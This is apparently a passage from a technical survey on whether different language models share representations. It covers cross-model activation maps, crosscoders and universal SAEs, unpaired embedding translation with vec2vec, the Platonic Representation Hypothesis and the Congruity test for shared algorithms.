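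Puri and colleagues also steered the models with ten transferred concepts. They scored steering by the percentage of the possible increase in on-topic outputs that it achieved at the best steering strength. Random directions mostly scored below 8. Orthogonal Procrustes scored about 24 in GPT-2 and Qwen, between 27 and 55 in single layers of Llama, and 85 when they steered several Llama layers at once. This is good evidence that a concept from one model family can have a similar effect in another, though ten concepts is a small sample.

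#### More flexible maps

Fitting a map also requires choosing which layers to compare. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learn this choice from data in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Their method, MATCHA, builds each layer of the target model by taking a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers, with weights that depend on the input, and then applying a linear map and a small nonlinear network. They tested it on the 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families, using 300 held-out prompts.

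The test was whether each prompt's mapped activation was closer to the target model's activation for that prompt than to its activations for the other prompts. This was true in 81–85% of cases, compared with 69–76% for a version that pairs layers by relative depth. Using only the most heavily weighted source layer made the results much worse. A concept may therefore be spread over several layers, so comparing one layer with another can miss it.

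But recognising a prompt is a fairly easy test, because choosing among 300 prompts takes only about eight bits of information, and the general topic may supply most of them. Detecting hallucinations is a harder test. When Sudakov and colleagues applied one model's probe to activations mapped from another, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MATCHA's lead was also small on this test, and the best of the other methods reached 0.65 to 0.66.

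A nonlinear map tests a weaker relation than linear equivalence. It can turn a straight line in one space into a curve in the other, so a concept vector may no longer have a single counterpart. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead restricts the map, fitting it only between the main directions of each space. For the two Gemma models, using 100 directions in each would reduce the number of weights to fit from about 8.3 million to 10,000. However, the restricted map could lose concepts that lie mostly outside those directions.

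### One dictionary for two models

We can also avoid matching by training a single dictionary on both models. Lan and colleagues mention two designs, crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, and universal SAEs, which Thasarathan and colleagues introduced in 2025. A crosscoder computes one value for each atom from both activations,

fᵢ = ReLU(⟨eᵢ, h_A⟩ + ⟨e′ᵢ, h_B⟩ + cᵢ),

and uses it to reconstruct both, with decoder vectors dᵢ for model A and d′ᵢ for model B. A universal SAE computes the values from one model's activation and reconstructs the activations of all the models from them. In both designs, an atom has one value but a separate decoder vector for each model, and we can compare the lengths of these vectors. If one of them is close to zero, the usual reading is that the concept belongs only to the other model.

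The relation here is equivalence up to permutation and positive scaling, but training assumes it instead of testing it. Each atom comes with a counterpart, whether or not the models agree. To see how this can go wrong, suppose model A represents only redness and model B only ripeness, and that both have the value 1 on the same texts. The crosscoder can use two atoms, one for each model, or merge them into one atom with a decoder vector in each. If all these vectors have length one, the costs are:

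| Sparsity rule | Two separate atoms | One merged atom |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active atoms | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of the lengths of the two vectors | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the two vectors joined into one | 2 | 1.41 |

Two of the three rules favour the merged atom, which we would then report as a shared concept. Texts about red but unripe fruit would be evidence against merging, but if they are rare, the saving from merging may outweigh the error on those texts.

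The penalty can also hide a shared concept, because it shortens decoder vectors just as it shrank code values in the previous section. Suppose an atom with the value 1 should add a vector of length 2 in model A and 0.3 in model B, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. The penalty then shortens the vector in A to 1.5 and the one in B to 0, so the concept looks unique to A.

To help test whether atoms are shared, we can compute the values from one model alone and measure how well they reconstruct the other model's activations on held-out texts. We can also train the same dictionary on shuffled pairs of activations and count how many atoms still look shared, or look for the same atoms in SAEs trained separately on each model. None of these checks would reveal the merger of redness and ripeness if the two always occur together. To detect that, we need texts where one occurs without the other,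 or an intervention in each model.

### Alignment without paired inputs

The methods so far need both models' activations for the same inputs. The method of Jha and colleagues, vec2vec, needs only two separate collections of text vectors, one from each model. A network translates the vectors of each model into a common space and from there into the other model's space. Training combines four aims:

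1. A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
2. Translating a vector into the common space and back to its own model should return the original.
3. Translating it to the other model and back should also return the original.
4. The inner products between texts should stay the same after translation.

The third aim isn't enough to find the right translation, because any invertible map satisfies it when paired with its inverse, even one that maps texts about cats to texts about dogs. The fourth aim also constrains the geometry. When Jha and colleagues left out the fourth aim for one pair of models, the share of texts with the right nearest neighbour fell from 91% to about 0%.

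The method therefore tests for something close to equivalence up to rotation, although the translator itself can be nonlinear. It assumes that the two collections contain similar kinds of text and that the two clouds of vectors have nearly the same shape, with no symmetry. If the vectors were spread equally in all directions, every rotation would fit equally well, and the right one could not be identified. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same task, so its test is closer to one for linear equivalence.

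Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages per model, with no passage shared between models, and tested it on other passages from the same source. The translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The average cosine similarity between the translated and correct vectors was between 0.74 and 0.92.

The cosine alone would be misleading. For one pair of models, a baseline method matched almost every text with the wrong one but still had a cosine of 0.83, because all the vectors in the target space are fairly similar. On this pair, vec2vec had the same cosine but found the right text in 84% of cases. On medical records, which differ greatly from the training texts, its cosine for the same pair was 0.82, but it found the right record in only 1% of cases. Across all pairs of models built on different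 pretrained networks, it found the right record in between 1% and 60% of cases.

Results were also weaker for CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, with between 0% and 72% of texts matched correctly. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues tried several starting points and kept the best. Their results therefore show that a translation can be found, but not how often a single training run finds one. The vectors they compared represent whole texts, not atoms inside a network, so the results are evidence about overall geometry but do not establish whether the models have the same individual concepts.

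### Whether models converge on one representation

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that as models become larger and better, their representations become more alike, even between models of images and models of text. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which networks with the same objective and type of data converge on a universal space, and we can learn to translate between their representations without paired examples. Their results on ordinary text support this for the models they tested, but the results on medical records and CLIP show its limits.

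The most serious criticism is that the usual measures can show convergence even when models aren't converging. Some scores rise with the width and number of the layers compared, and larger models have wider layers and more of them, so their scores would rise with size anyway. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in 2026. The convergence in measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained, so they propose the weaker hypothesis that models converge on local neighbourhoods.

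Even the original hypothesis would not imply that models share atoms, because their atoms could still differ by a rotation. Evidence about atoms has to come from studies like that of Lan and colleagues, who found similar arrangements for a minority of atoms and describe the universality they found as weak. We should not expect complete agreement between models, because even two SAEs on the same network share only some of their atoms.

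Shared training data could also explain any agreement between the models. Most of them learned from large collections of web text, which probably overlap. Their representations may therefore be similar because their data is similar, rather than because any good model would have to find the same structure.

### Testing for a shared algorithm

Two models could solve a task the same way with different atoms, or have similar atoms and use them differently. Sun and Toneva therefore ask whether two models share a mechanistic interpretation, meaning a description of the algorithm they use to solve a task. They call this interpretive equivalence and test for it without writing the description down. Their test uses the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

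The test, called Congruity, works as follows:

1. Find the parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter or remove some of these parts to make a variant. The variant should still use the same algorithm as the original.
3. Measure how well linear maps turn the original's representations into the variant's and back. Do the same for the original and the other model.
4. Note whether the original is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model.
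5. Repeat this many times, starting from each model equally often.

If the two models use the same algorithm, the other model should be like one more variant, so the original's own variant should be closer about half the time. If s is the number of times that the variant is closer and n is the number of rounds, with two comparisons in each, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the variant is closer in 11 of them, the score is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9. If it is closer in all 20, the score is 0.

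This score separated sorting from counting in small Transformers with known algorithms. Sun and Toneva also applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia solve this task with different circuits, which are the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. If this holds up, researchers could interpret a small model and apply the result to a larger one.

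The experiment can't fully separate the effect of using the same algorithm from the effect of belonging to the same model family. Models in one family also share an architecture, a tokenizer and training data, and any of these could make their representations similar. A stronger test would use two models from different families that solve a task in the same way, or two from the same family that solve it differently. Two pairs of GPT-2 and Pythia models also had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain.

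They also used the score to compare tasks within GPT-2. Predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech had a score of 0.48. The score was higher for tokens that depend mainly on grammar, such as full stops and closing brackets, but not for articles or prepositions. They had expected this result, though they chose the token groups by rule of thumb.

The method requires some interpretation of the model, though less than a full explanation would. To make variants, we must know which parts of the network the task doesn't use, and for the sentence task, Sun and Toneva took this from the earlier circuit studies. The score also depends on how much we change those parts. If the changes are tiny, a variant is always closer to its original than the other model is, so the score is 0 even if both models use the same algorithm. If the changes are very large, the other model may always be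 closer, which also gives 0. The test therefore needs variants that differ from each other about as much as separately trained models with the same algorithm do, and we don't know how much that is for a real language model.
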